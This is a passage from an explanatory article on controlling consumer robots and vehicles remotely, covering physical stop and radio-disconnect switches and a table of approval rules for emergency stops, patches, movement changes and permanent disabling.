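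A local stop switch protects people in the room even when every key has failed. It has to be independent of the software, because on many devices the power button only signals the main computer, and an update can change how the computer responds. The switch should physically interrupt the current to the motors. For a vacuum or a mower, this is simple and cheap. A two-legged robot would collapse, so it needs a small separate controller, with its program in memory that nobody can rewrite, to make it crouch first. A timer should then cut the power after a few seconds, whether or not the robot has crouched.

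The switch should be on the machine and connected by wire. A wireless emergency stop is one more remote-command channel, as the flaw in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 showed. But a wired switch doesn't help someone who can't reach it, for example because the robot has pinned them down. Makers could reduce that risk by putting switches on both sides of the robot.

A switch that cuts the motors can't stop the vendor from disabling a robot. To prevent that, the owner needs a second switch that disconnects the radio before the command arrives, and a robot that keeps working without a connection. Both switches need more caution in a car. Cutting the motor at motorway speed could kill people, so the motor switch should work only when the car is stationary or moving very slowly.

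### A different rule for each kind of command

A single approval rule for all commands would be either too slow for an emergency stop or too lax for a permanent shutdown. The scheme in the table is an inference from the designs and cases above. No existing law sets it out, and its time limits are only examples.

| Command | Before it takes effect | Afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | No approval for one machine; a fleet-wide stop lapses after an hour unless an outside keyholder confirms it | Vendor tells owners and logs the reason | Even an hour can do serious harm in a city |
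| Security patch | Witnesses confirm they have seen it; the vendor releases it in stages | Witnesses finish examining it | Some machines install it before the examination ends |
| Change of movement | Outside laboratory tests it; owner agrees | Owner can go back to the earlier behaviour | Tests miss rare or hidden behaviour |
| Permanent disabling | Vendor and an outside keyholder in another country sign; owners get weeks of notice | Public record of who approved it and why | Vendor can still close its servers |

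The emergency stop gets the lightest rule because a delay could injure someone, while a household can put up with an idle vacuum for an hour. Stopping a bus or car can itself be dangerous, so the command for those vehicles should be to pull over and park. Machines should accept only one unconfirmed fleet-wide stop a day. Otherwise an attacker could send a new one every hour and keep the fleet still indefinitely.

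Permanent disabling is at the other extreme, because it is rarely urgent. Amazon gave its customers 12 weeks before it shut down its security robots, which is ample time for an outsider to review the decision. The main exception is theft, when the owner's request could replace the outside signature, provided the vendor checks who is asking.

Letting owners return to earlier movement software conflicts with the usual block on installing older versions, which Uptane also applies by default. A vendor could get around the block by reissuing the old software under a new version number, with any security holes fixed, but it would then have to maintain two versions.

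The scheme also depends on vendors labeling updates correctly. A vendor under pressure could present a change to how a machine moves as a security patch, and even an honest vendor can be wrong about what an update will affect, as Jeep was. Separate keys would help. If the motor controller accepts only files that have passed the stricter procedure, a patch for the Wi-Fi software can't rewrite it, whatever the vendor calls the patch. Uptane already lets a maker assign different keys to different controllers' files. But if a robot uses a single neural network to turn camera images directly into movements, any patch to how it sees also changes how it moves, and would have to go through the stricter, slower procedure.
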